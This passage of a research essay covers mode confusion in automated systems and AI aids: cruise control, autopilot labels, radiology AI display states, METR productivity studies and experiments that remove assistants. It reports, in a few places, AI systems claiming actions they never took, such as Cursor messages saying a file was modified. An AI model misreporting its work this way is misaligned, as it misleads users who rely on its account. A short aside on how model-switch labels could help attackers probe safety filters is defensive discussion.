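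Such requests are consistent with people relying on assistance that isn't there, and alternating between tools could well produce them. In 2023 OpenAI made its own chat product able to run code, at first only for paying users who turned the feature on, so the same request could be sensible in one chat window and mistaken in another that looked much like it. But the logs do not record which other tools a user had tried or what the user believed, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that some people may have been testing what the assistant could do. The 4 percent is therefore the rate of requests that would not work, and an unknown share of those were mode errors.

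The assistant's replies often did little to help users learn what it could not do. Only a minority of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, and some replies were written as if the assistant had done something it could not do. Among the most common misconceptions, the assistant refused least often where a false answer was easiest to produce. Such answers could mislead users in the same way as the message in Cursor.

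Companies that make coding tools could count mode errors more accurately using their own logs. If a user asks for a file edit in ask mode, then switches to agent mode within a minute and repeats the request, the user has probably noticed and corrected a mode error. This method would miss errors that users never notice. To find those, a tool could occasionally hide its mode indicator and ask the user which mode is active.

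### Tasks with AI allowed and tasks without

The best-known experiment on programmers who alternate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks of up to about two hours, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks in total and earned $150 an hour. On tasks without AI, they could use search engines but not chat assistants, agents or code completion based on a language model.

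Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

The developers knew when they had the aid but misjudged how much it helped, so the result is not evidence of mode confusion. It shows that people who alternate between the two conditions can still misjudge which is faster, despite having every chance to compare them. A programmer who wrongly believes the aid saves time will choose the assisted mode when working alone would be quicker. The speed result is weak evidence about current AI, because the tools date from the first half of 2025.

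The trial was designed to measure the value of AI, so it has no group that never used it. Any harm to unaided work would have made AI look better than it was, as in the colonoscopy trials where the same doctors worked in both arms, so such harm could not explain the slowdown. The developers recorded their screens, and the recordings would be a good place to look for slips such as leaving completion switched on during a task without AI, the mode error this design makes easy to commit.

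### Why the design stopped working

METR began a second study with the same method in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the results were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that would make them work without AI.

The full account by METR (2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

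| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 in the first study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of those 16, in the second study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others could not say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. The new study also paid only $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing work.

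Some of this had already happened in the first study. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 19 percent slowdown may therefore have made AI look somewhat less useful than it was, even in early 2025.

The refusals show a change in what people are willing to do unaided, but they don't show whether people still can. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The reluctance may be sensible if the AI really does save developers hours.

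METR has since tried a different design. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, everyone worked on making the same AI training program run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fixing the task stops participants from holding back tasks they would hate to do without AI. But everyone in the pilot had an AI, so it provides no evidence about unaided work. If other researchers also compare only AI-assisted groups, there will be less and less evidence about what programmers do without an assistant.

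### Three experiments that took the assistant away

Other researchers have tested people on problems that need no programming training, right after removing an AI assistant. The largest set of these experiments, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), found that having an assistant harmed people's later work without it. Participants recruited online worked through a series of problems. Half the participants had a chat assistant in a panel beside the problems, and in the fraction experiments it had been given the answers. The panel then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone.

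| Problems (people analysed) | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | AI removed | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Never had AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | AI removed | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Never had AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading (168) | AI removed | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Never had AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The last column is what remains after the other two. In each experiment, skipping accounts for roughly half the difference in problems solved, though some people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong anyway.

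The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where the assistant could supply the answers. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available, and the gap was six points, down from 17 in the first. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment. The reading experiment also had a test beforehand, though with only one question, and found a clear difference in both measures.

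The control group also had more practice. By the time its members reached the three final fraction problems, they had worked through 11 or 12 others by themselves and had seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the final problems was a repeat. In the AI group, 61 percent said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Their solve rate was 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, but the final problems were harder, so the drop doesn't show that they had lost any skill. As with the drivers in Miller's simulator, part of the gap between the two groups is improvement that the assisted group missed.

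Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found neither harm nor a reliable benefit from playing Othello with an assistant before playing alone. They had 111 people finish one game with a chat assistant that knew the best move, then finish two similar games alone. Another 100 people played all three games alone.

| Average | Had AI in the first game | Never had AI |
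|---|---|---|
| Discs in the first game | 27.3 | 21.5 |
| Difference in discs in the later games, both groups alone | 0.25 more (interval 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more) | – |
| Own rating of success in the later games, from 1 to 7 | 2.95 | 2.51 |

The assisted players rated their unaided success higher, although they had not played noticeably better. They may have credited themselves with some of the assistant's skill, or a good first game may have left them more cheerful. The difference is modest, and in both groups people who did better tended to rate themselves higher, so they still had some sense of how well they were doing.

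The third experiment found no harm and a small benefit for some. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a café. Those with an AI assistant wrote much better replies. Everyone then answered questions without AI about the cause of the problem and the facts of the case. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher, a statistically significant gain. Among people with more education, the gain was 0.07, which could be chance.

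The researchers estimate that 13 percent of the control group secretly used AI for the email, which would make the two groups slightly more alike and could hide some harm as well as some benefit.

### Why these results are not mode confusion

In all three experiments, people could tell that the assistant was gone. Liu and colleagues did not warn the AI group when they removed ChatGPT, but they had said at the start that it would be unavailable for some problems, and its panel disappeared from the screen. None of the studies reports asking people whether they knew the assistant was gone, but anyone who still expected help would almost certainly have found out within a few seconds, when they tried to type a question.

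Liu and colleagues assigned the assistant at random, so the lower scores in their experiments are a carryover effect. The skipping suggests reduced effort, because pay did not depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers from an AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel like more trouble than before. The higher self-ratings in Othello suggest that people misjudged their ability. Because people do not forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, deskilling is an unlikely explanation for any of these results.

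The published skip rate in the reading experiment could conceal a few mode errors. It combines the skips that people chose openly with answers given within five seconds, which the researchers also counted as skips because that was too soon for anyone to have read the texts. With the assistant there, a person could leave the texts unread and ask for the answer. Someone who still didn't read them after the assistant's panel had gone would be keeping up a habit from the other mode, despite knowing that the mode had changed. But someone who just wanted to finish would behave the same way.

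The experiments lacked the conditions that make mode errors likely elsewhere. People had to ask the assistant for help, and its panel took up part of the screen. A test closer to those conditions would use help that appears unprompted, such as a spelling checker or code completion, and switch it off without changing how the screen looks.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks may better explain why one study found harm and the others did not. All three tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so timing cannot account for the difference.

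| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cruces and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 5 to 12 short problems | One game | One business email |
| Test without AI | Three more problems, mostly new | Two new games | Questions about the same business problem |
| Practice the control group gained | Considerable | One game | One email |
| Reward for doing well alone | None | None described | Part of a prize worth up to about $18 |
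| Result after removal | Worse, with more skipping | About the same | The same or slightly better |

The test in Argentina favoured former AI users most, because it covered a problem the assistant had just helped them solve and they could do well by remembering its answer. Cruces and colleagues say that it does not measure whether people could solve a new problem of the same kind. Liu's participants had to produce new answers, and they were compared with people who had spent the session practising. The Othello test was also new, but the control group had played only one earlier game, so the AI users had missed less practice.

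The prize may also have mattered. Paying for right answers should restore much of the loss if AI mostly makes people less willing to try, but should help less if AI deprives them of practice. Running Liu's experiment with and without a prize would be a cheap way to find out, but nobody has done it.

How people used the assistant seems to matter in all three studies. In Liu's second experiment, people who asked mainly for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about as many as the control group. Othello players who often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better alone later, while those who often asked for the next move did better with help and worse without it. In Argentina, people who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the later questions only if they also spent a long time on the email. However, none of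 these comparisons was randomized, so the assistant may not explain the differences. People who like to think a problem through may both ask for hints and do well alone.

These tasks are very different from the work of a programmer with years of experience who loses an assistant for an afternoon. That programmer has more skill to fall back on, but also a much longer habit of getting help. Kreitmeir and Raschky, as summarised by Cruces and colleagues, studied programmers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub when Italy banned ChatGPT. The productivity gap between more and less experienced users widened in favour of the experienced. Everyone affected knew about the ban, so this is not mode confusion either, and the study does not separate the loss of the tool's help from any lasting effect of having used it.

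Programmers who go back to working by hand also have to work with the code the agent wrote. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that edits code directly with a chat that only offers guidance, then had people extend the code they had produced. The agent made them more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. A programmer who knows which mode the tool is in, and who can program as well as ever, may still be slow or make mistakes because the code is unfamiliar.

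## How a system can show that it is on and what it covers

Many of the errors described so far happened where two states that called for different behaviour looked alike. A dark blind-spot lamp can mean a clear lane or a car without the lamp, and an unmarked X-ray can mean that the AI found nothing or that it never ran. Any aid should therefore meet a minimum requirement: if two of its states call for different behaviour from the user, the user must be able to tell them apart. Let r(s) be the right behaviour in state s and o(s) what the user can see, hear or feel in that state. Then for every pair of states s and t,

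r(s) ≠ r(t) ⇒ o(s) ≠ o(t)

A display can show different states in the same way if they call for the same behaviour from the user. This keeps displays manageable, since a machine can have hundreds of internal states that make no difference to its user.

### Checking a design on paper

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, apply a check of this kind to an incident in Degani's own car. On a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. He then took an exit that ran downhill, uphill and into a curve before a busy intersection, and lifted his foot off the accelerator to slow down. The cruise control cut in just below 40, and the jolt made him lose control. The car sped into the intersection, which was empty.

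Andre and Degani describe five levels of sharing speed control between driver and machine.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver | What happens if the driver's foot is off both pedals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed | The car slows down |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Controls the speed | The car slows down |
| 3 | On, speed stored, but the driver has braked | Controls the speed | The car slows down until the driver presses "resume" |
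| 4 | On and engaged | Overrides it with the accelerator | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
| 5 | On and controlling the speed | Idle | The car holds the set speed |

Their check is whether a driver who knows exactly how the system works, but remembers nothing about the trip so far, could predict the car's next move from the display and controls alone. In Degani's car the driver could not, because levels 2 and 4 look identical. In both, the switch is in the same position, the driver's foot is on the accelerator, and no lamp shows whether a speed is set. A lamp for "engaged" would have removed this ambiguity, but better training would not have.

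Ruling out memory seems reasonable, because Degani forgot after ten miles and people who alternate between machines may remember the state of the wrong one. In the model, touching the brake at any of the five levels leaves the driver in control of the speed, so a driver who is unsure can do this as a precaution. Degani did not take this precaution because he had no doubt that he was driving manually, which makes this a mode error with mode confusion. This is a single incident that one of the paper's authors recalls.

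Listing every state becomes difficult when several people, computers and procedures affect the outcome. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapt system theoretic process analysis (STPA), a broader safety method, to the problem. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and diagram who or what controls what. For each control action, they ask when taking, omitting or mistiming it would be dangerous, and then why somebody might do so. In the control model that Thomas (2018) presents for such analyses, people act on their beliefs about the machine, and form those beliefs from its feedback and other information.

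Bishop and colleagues use the Boeing 777's autopilot as their example. An analyst applying the method to the Asiana crash would start from a dangerous omission, in this case leaving the thrust levers at idle while the autothrottle is in HOLD. The analyst would then ask whether a busy pilot would notice the word "HOLD" on the display and know what it means. If not, the analysis should lead to a new requirement, such as a low-speed alert suited to landing.

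Thomas says engineers can use STPA before a simulator or a detailed model exists, whereas Degani's check needs a full list of states. But STPA depends more on the analysts' imagination, and neither method measures how often people make errors.

Designers can address mode errors without adding an indicator. Some cars have a gear lever that springs back to the centre, so its position doesn't show whether the car is in park. Thomas notes that the Audi A8 has a similar lever but applies the parking brake automatically if the driver gets out.

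### Labels that pilots looked at and did not use

A design can pass both checks and still fail because people don't look at the indicator or don't understand it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the plan, in which ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers built in several events that careful monitoring should catch, including some artificial changes to the mode labels.

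Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an event in which the autopilot was in a mode labelled "VNAV ALT" during the cruise. This mode keeps the aircraft level when it reaches the point where it should start to descend. The pilots needed "VNAV PTH", which follows the planned descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the "VNAV ALT" label but did not change the mode.

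In one of the few direct counts of mode errors, 16 of 20 pilots left the autopilot alone in VNAV ALT, which would have been right in VNAV PTH. Many of those whose aircraft stayed level were surprised, so they had been wrong about either which mode was active or what it does. The count is weak evidence about ordinary flights, because the researchers designed the situation to induce the error.

A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at it, but it would have done less for the other nine. The two labels differ by a few letters, which formally meets the requirement, but a pilot has to remember what those letters imply for the descent. Some of the nine may also have looked at the label without taking it in. Mumaw and Billman note that a pilot's eyes can rest on a display while their mind is on a radio message or a holiday. To find out where the process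 failed, they recommend combining eye tracking with what pilots do, say and know about the modes.

Other evidence suggests that pilots often miss labels. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes even though a green box briefly highlighted each one. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path after the autopilot changed its vertical mode without a command, although the display had shown every change in the normal way. Both results are compatible with mode errors, but neither is a count of them, because the first measures whether pilots noticed mode changes and the second measures flight path.

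One incident report in Rosenkrans's article describes a 737 captain who was turning to a new heading in 2007 when the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake. The steering display switched from the mode for a selected heading to one that follows the pilot's control wheel, and neither pilot noticed. They were about 70 degrees off course when air traffic control corrected them.

Boeing has tried labels that describe the flight path instead of the software. One design, described by Rosenkrans, would use words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN" and replace the roughly 25 modes on a typical airliner with seven. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw observes that displays on the newest airliners have nevertheless changed little, and attributes this to cost, because a new display can bring certification risk, extra training and the loss of a common licence with older models. These costs help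 preserve labels that pilots misread. Mumaw proposes adding a screen to existing aircraft that shows in simple graphics what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next.

The FAA's guidance suggests a smaller step, which is to box or flash a newly engaged mode for about ten seconds, as the 777 did when its autothrottle entered HOLD on the Asiana flight. Anyone who looks after the highlight disappears sees only ordinary letters. This is a particular problem for people who alternate, because they often start work after the change has happened. A radiologist who sits down at a workstation an hour after the AI switched off needs an indicator that stays visible for as long as the AI is off.

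### Sound, vibration and light

People are better at noticing a change when they can perceive the display without looking straight at it. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two experiments in which instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator and reported mode changes they had not commanded. Some had only the standard label. Others had a more prominent label, a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors, or a small device that vibrated on the wrist.

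Light and vibration both helped pilots detect the changes without harming their flying or their detection of other aircraft. When the pilots were busiest, those with the vibrating wrist device noticed nearly every change, while those with the lights still missed many. A follow-up experiment suggests one reason is that lights in the corner of the eye attract less attention against a moving background of similar colours, which modern cockpit displays usually have.

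The signals also showed which of two changes had occurred, through the colour of the light or the side of the wrist (inner or outer) that felt the vibration. Pilots misidentified one of 576 changes with light and seven of 168 with vibration. However, a real autopilot has far more than two modes, and the pilots knew that detecting changes was part of their task.

Drivers need to know when assistance is about to reach its limits as well as when it has stopped. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 people use Level 2 automation in a simulator over three weeks. The car could stop steering in sharp bends while still controlling its speed, and fog, worn lane markings and traffic jams could also interrupt the assistance. Part of the design problem was therefore to show drivers which part of the driving they had to take over. One group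 had a basic visual display, and the other had an interface that used several senses and indicated how close the automation was to its limits.

The richer interface improved mode awareness and trust, but only in some situations. It also helped drivers understand the automation's limits, but they did not necessarily drive better when the assistance stopped. An indicator can therefore correct what people believe about a system without leading them to take the right action in time.

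Some displays rate how well the aid is working. The simulator in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) had a tablet that showed whether automated driving was available, listed events ahead such as roadworks, and rated the car's perception of its surroundings as excellent, medium or poor. This helps drivers distinguish whether the system is on from whether it can handle the road. But drivers need to know what to do differently when the rating is "medium" rather than "excellent". If they should do nothing differently, the extra level adds clutter, and a plain instruction such as "hands on the wheel" would be more useful.

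Aviation has a similar idea, which some specialists call "bark before bite". An autopilot can hold an aircraft steady for a long time while ice builds up on one wing, then disconnect when it can no longer compensate. The FAA suggests that a sound may be appropriate before the autopilot disconnects, so the pilot can take over deliberately.

### The price of being noticed

Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 publications and found drawbacks to every kind of signal. Cockpit noise masks sounds, and pilots in one study rejected sound as their main source of information. Vibration works but can become annoying when it is imprecise, and one study found that feedback through the steering wheel worsened drivers' responses. More icons and messages add to already crowded screens.

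Words on a screen are the most common indicator, but designers have no shared vocabulary for them. The same review found "assist", "auto", "autopilot" and "supervised" in different systems. People can learn the terms of a product they use all day, but they have to translate between sets of terms when they move between products.

False alarms can also harm work that has nothing to do with the alarm. In a dissertation on alerts, Colcombe found that people whose aid gave more false alarms did worse at a tracking task and remembered less accurately. Sounds drew attention quickly to the alert and away from whatever else the person was doing. Sarter recommends graded alerts, which show whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, so that a busy operator can decide whether to interrupt their work. In Colcombe's experiments, however, graded alerts did not reduce the harm from false alarms.

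Warnings about rare failures are especially prone to this problem. Suppose an AI fails on five of every 1,000 images, and a monitoring program catches all five but also gives false warnings on ten others. Two-thirds of its warnings are then false, although the program is wrong about only one percent of images. Radiologists who check a few warnings and find the AI working will probably stop checking.

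*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the example of a marathon runner in hospital, whose resting heart rate can be low enough to set off the alarm constantly although nothing is wrong. The paper recommends judging each signal together with the others around it, because a signal that stands out in a test may go unnoticed among the competing alarms of a real ward.

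Researchers know little about how quickly people stop noticing a working indicator. Most of the studies that Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed took place in simulators or laboratories. They found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

### Five states of an image-reading aid

A design for the radiologist's blank screen shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose the AI looks for lung nodules on chest X-rays.

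| State | What the screen shows | What the reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A small label, "Analysed for nodules", and a mark on each suspicious area | Judge each mark and search the rest of the image |
| No finding | The same small label and no marks | Search the image, since the AI misses some nodules |
| Not run | A thick grey border and "Not analysed: waiting" or "Not analysed: not sent" | Search as if there were no AI, and decide whether to wait for the result |
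| Failed | The same border and "Not analysed: error" | Search as if there were no AI, and rerun the analysis or report the fault |
| Image type not supported | The same border and "Not analysed: side view" | Search as if there were no AI, and expect no result |

The last three states share a border because they require the same kind of search, but each has its own wording because the follow-up differs. A sixth message, "Marks hidden", would appear when someone has turned the marks off.

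The software that displays the X-ray should draw the border by default and remove it only when a completed result arrives for that image. The border then stays in place if the AI crashes or the network goes down. A design that adds the border only when the AI reports a failure doesn't work in these cases, because the report never arrives.

The label specifies nodules because "Analysed" alone could suggest that the AI had also looked for a collapsed lung. Similarly, if the worklist sorts images by suspicion, those without a score should be in a separate group, not among the low scores.

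Unlike a nuisance alert, the border is always true and always calls for a full search. People could still stop noticing it in a department where a third of the images are side views. Hospitals could reduce that risk by sending unsupported images to a separate list, so that a border in the main list remains unusual. Nobody appears to have tested this complete design.

### Should the display report "no finding"?

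An explicit all-clear may cause misses, as it seemed to do among Patterson and Kunar's students. The design above avoids the words "no finding", but a reader can easily work out that the AI found nothing on an analysed image without marks. Whether the neutral wording makes people search more carefully is an open question.

A hospital could go further and remove the small label. An image on which the AI had found nothing would then have no marks, and only the grey border would show that the AI was not running. This may be the best arrangement for a radiologist who always works with this system, because it keeps the screen uncluttered during normal operation and still reveals an outage.

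This design works less well for a radiologist who also reads for a hospital with no AI, where every image is blank and has no border. Out of habit from the first hospital, the radiologist would treat such an image as analysed, so the design is unambiguous only for people who work in one hospital. People who alternate therefore have the greatest need for a positive sign that the AI has run.

The invented figures from the mammography example give a rough idea of how much harm such a label could do before it stopped being worthwhile. In that example, failing to notice that the AI was missing lowered detection by 15 percentage points. Suppose that without the label the radiologist never notices, and with it always does. If the AI fails to run on a share f of images and the label lowers detection on analysed images by x points, the label is worth having when

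15f > (1 − f)x

If the AI is missing on 5 percent of images, x must be below about 0.8 points, and if it is missing on 2 percent, below about 0.3. The label benefits only patients whose images the AI never analysed, so when the AI is rarely missing, even a little carelessness caused by the label could outweigh that benefit.

An experiment could measure how a status label affects the number of cancers radiologists miss, both on images the AI has analysed and on images it has not. Each radiologist would use one of three versions of the system (no label, "Analysed" or "No finding"), and the researchers would turn the AI off for a few images. After some images, they would ask the radiologist whether the AI had run, which would show whether mode confusion explained the misses.

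### What a language model leaves out

Language models have a harder version of the blank-screen problem, because they produce fluent text in nearly every state.

| What has happened | What the answer can look like | What the user should do differently |
|---|---|---|
| The search tool was unavailable | An answer based on a current search | Check anything that may have changed recently |
| The software dropped part of a long conversation or document | An answer based on all of it | Supply the missing part again, or divide the task |
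| A weaker model answered | An answer from the model the user selected | Check difficult work more closely, or try again later |

All three fail the requirement unless something besides the answer shows the state. The software around the model should provide that indicator, since the model's own text can be wrong about what has happened, as with the "I modified this file" messages in Cursor. If the software prints "6 pages searched" after a search has run and "Search unavailable" when it has not, the user doesn't have to rely on the model's text.

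A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a developer's choice about how to handle longer conversations can create a silent failure. OpenAI's documentation for its Responses interface, which developers use to build their own products, describes two options. With automatic truncation, the software drops part of the conversation and continues, so a user may wrongly assume the model read all of it. With truncation disabled, the request fails with an error, which is inconvenient but prevents that mistake. A developer who chooses automatic truncation needs to add a notice, ideally one that identifies the missing part.

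Substituting one model for another is harder to notice because nothing stops working. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some of Fable 5's requests to a weaker model. A programmer might usually accept the stronger model's review of security code after a quick look. Doing the same when the weaker model has answered, without knowing it, is a mode error. The wording of the answer may not reveal the switch, and a flaw that the weaker model missed may stay hidden for months.

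OpenAI has also switched models within a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that could send individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. ChatGPT would identify the active model when the user asked, which helps only people who already suspect a switch. Because the switch applies to single messages, a model name at the top of the window isn't enough either, and each answer needs its own label.

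Providers have a reason not to announce a switch to a weaker model. If a safety filter triggers the switch, an attacker can use a visible label to learn which requests the filter catches and more easily find wording that gets through. Naming the model without giving the reason would conceal some of this, but a patient attacker could still learn from the pattern. For most other users, the label only adds a few words to the screen. A provider could also decline the request openly and offer the weaker model as a choice. This would reveal just as much to an attacker, but it would make clear which model had answered.

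No published study appears to have measured how often people misjudge which model has answered them, so this risk is inferred from the design.

### What the rules require

Transparency rules cover both telling users that a product contains AI and showing them whether the AI is working on the current case. Users may need to be told only once that the product contains AI, but the indicator has to change whenever the AI's state changes.

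| Rule | What it covers | When people get the information | Would it reveal that the aid is missing now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | The status of driver assistance | While driving | Yes, if the system is off or on standby |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | The fact that a person is dealing with AI | By the first interaction | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | The presence of AI, its inputs and outputs, its performance and its limits | Mainly in the labelling | Not through labelling alone |

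UN Regulation 171 comes closest to requiring that a system show when it is on and what it covers. It applies to systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible, and it requires the car to show the driver the system's status. The car must also monitor whether the driver is engaged and give warnings if not, which offers some protection when a driver misreads the display. The United States does not take part in the agreement behind the regulation, so cars sold there do not have to meet it.

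Article 50 addresses a different problem, that people might mistake a machine for a human or a synthetic picture for a real one. When a system interacts directly with people, companies must design it to inform them that it is AI, unless this is obvious. A permanent "AI assistant" label can meet that duty even while the search tool is down, half the document is missing and a weaker model is answering. Article 14, which covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, is more relevant to mode awareness. It calls for designs that let the people in charge understand a system's limits, monitor its operation and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. But it does not prescribe an indicator for each case.

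The FDA's draft, like all its guidance, contains nonbinding recommendations. A radiologist can use labelling that lists supported image types to predict that the AI will skip a side view, but not to find out that the analysis of this morning's third X-ray failed.

When hospitals buy such software, they can go beyond the rules by requiring a visible "not analysed" state. They can test it before using the software on patients by disconnecting the AI and checking that every new image shows the border.

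## Switching rules, schedules and training for people who alternate

Designers and managers decide who switches the mode and how often, which affects how many chances people have to mistake one mode for the other. Most experiments on this concern *adaptive automation*, in which a computer takes over part of a job when a person seems overloaded and may hand it back when the workload falls.

### Who starts the switch

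Montgomery's (2001) report for NASA's Langley Research Center, *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, compared five ways of switching and counted mode errors directly. Seventeen students looked after a fictional water system. Their main task was to keep the levels of two reservoirs within limits. They also had to click on a bar whenever it turned red and press a key whenever one of four gauges rose above a line. A computer sometimes took over the gauges, and the label above them then changed from "Manual Mode" to "Automation Mode".

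In one arrangement, the students pressed a key to hand the gauges to the computer and pressed it again to take them back. In two others, the computer took over when a student's performance slipped, and the student decided when to take the gauges back. In the last two, the computer decided both when to take over and when to hand the gauges back. Within each of these pairs, the performance measure was based on the reservoirs alone in one arrangement and included the other tasks in the second. A tone and the label signaled the computer's changes.

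Pressing a gauge key while the computer was handling the gauges counted as a mode error. Because some arrangements used automation much more than others, Montgomery divided the number of errors by the number of screen updates during automation.

| Who made the switch | Updates in automation per test period | Gauge warnings correctly reset | Mode errors per 100 updates in automation |
|---|---|---|---|
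| Student, both ways | 19 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Computer switched automation on, student switched it off | 53 | 93% | 6.1 |
| Computer, both ways | 30 | 87% | 9.4 |

These errors are examples of overlooked active assistance, since the students were doing work the computer was already doing. They were harmless here, but Montgomery did not count the more dangerous opposite error, in which a student leaves a gauge alone because they think the computer is watching it. Any such omissions would be among the missed warnings, along with warnings the student didn't see.

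Montgomery's explanation is that the computer informed students of its changes instead of involving them. Another possibility is that students had already started some of the key presses when the computer took over. A student reaching for a key at that moment will press it whatever the label shows, much as the MD-88 captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode. This can't easily happen to people who make the switch themselves.

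If most errors occur just after a switch, frequent switching would also raise the error rate. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly three mode errors per test period under both kinds of computer-led switching, so the higher rate when the computer switched both ways may reflect more switches in less automated time. Montgomery doubted this, because judging performance by the reservoirs alone should also have caused more switching but did not raise the error rate. Montgomery still recommended that later studies examine the possibility.

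The arrangement with the fewest mode errors was not clearly the best. In the summary, Montgomery favours a combined method, in which the computer took over the gauges after considering all the tasks and the student decided when to take them back. With this method, students reset 95 percent of gauge warnings, compared with 86 percent when they made every switch themselves, and reacted to the red bar about an eighth of a second faster. But they did no better at the main task, and the gains came from leaving the gauges to the computer for longer.

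Students who made every switch themselves scored the most points, averaging 1,714 compared with 1,367 for the combined method, because only gauges reset by hand earned points. When Montgomery also gave credit for the computer's resets, the two scores were almost equal, at 1,872 and 1,869. The better method therefore depends on how much harm a mode error does compared with a missed warning.

A second experiment, with 18 students, tested a compromise in which the computer sounded a tone when it determined that automation should be switched on or off, and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the tone, the label changed colour in steps from white to red. Mode errors were about as common as when the computer switched automation on but not off, so the extra errors from switching both ways seemed to have disappeared. However, the experiment did not include fully automatic switching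 for comparison. Students also made fewer mode errors on the easier version of the main task when the computer waited for performance to keep getting worse before acting, probably because they spent less time in automation.

Experienced pilots also seem to benefit from making the switch themselves. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four flight-like tasks at once. The computer imposed automation in some sessions and recommended it in others, leaving the pilot to activate it. When they had the choice, pilots understood the situation better and spent less effort checking tasks that were already automated. Their workload rose when displays explained what the automation was doing and why, so showing explanations only on request may work better than showing them all the time.

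Vogl and colleagues did not report mode errors, so their results are compatible with Montgomery's but don't confirm them. They also acknowledge an argument for forced switching: a pilot who is incapacitated or slow to respond can't accept a recommendation. A reasonable rule would be to let the person make the switch unless they fail to respond in time.

### When to prompt a switch

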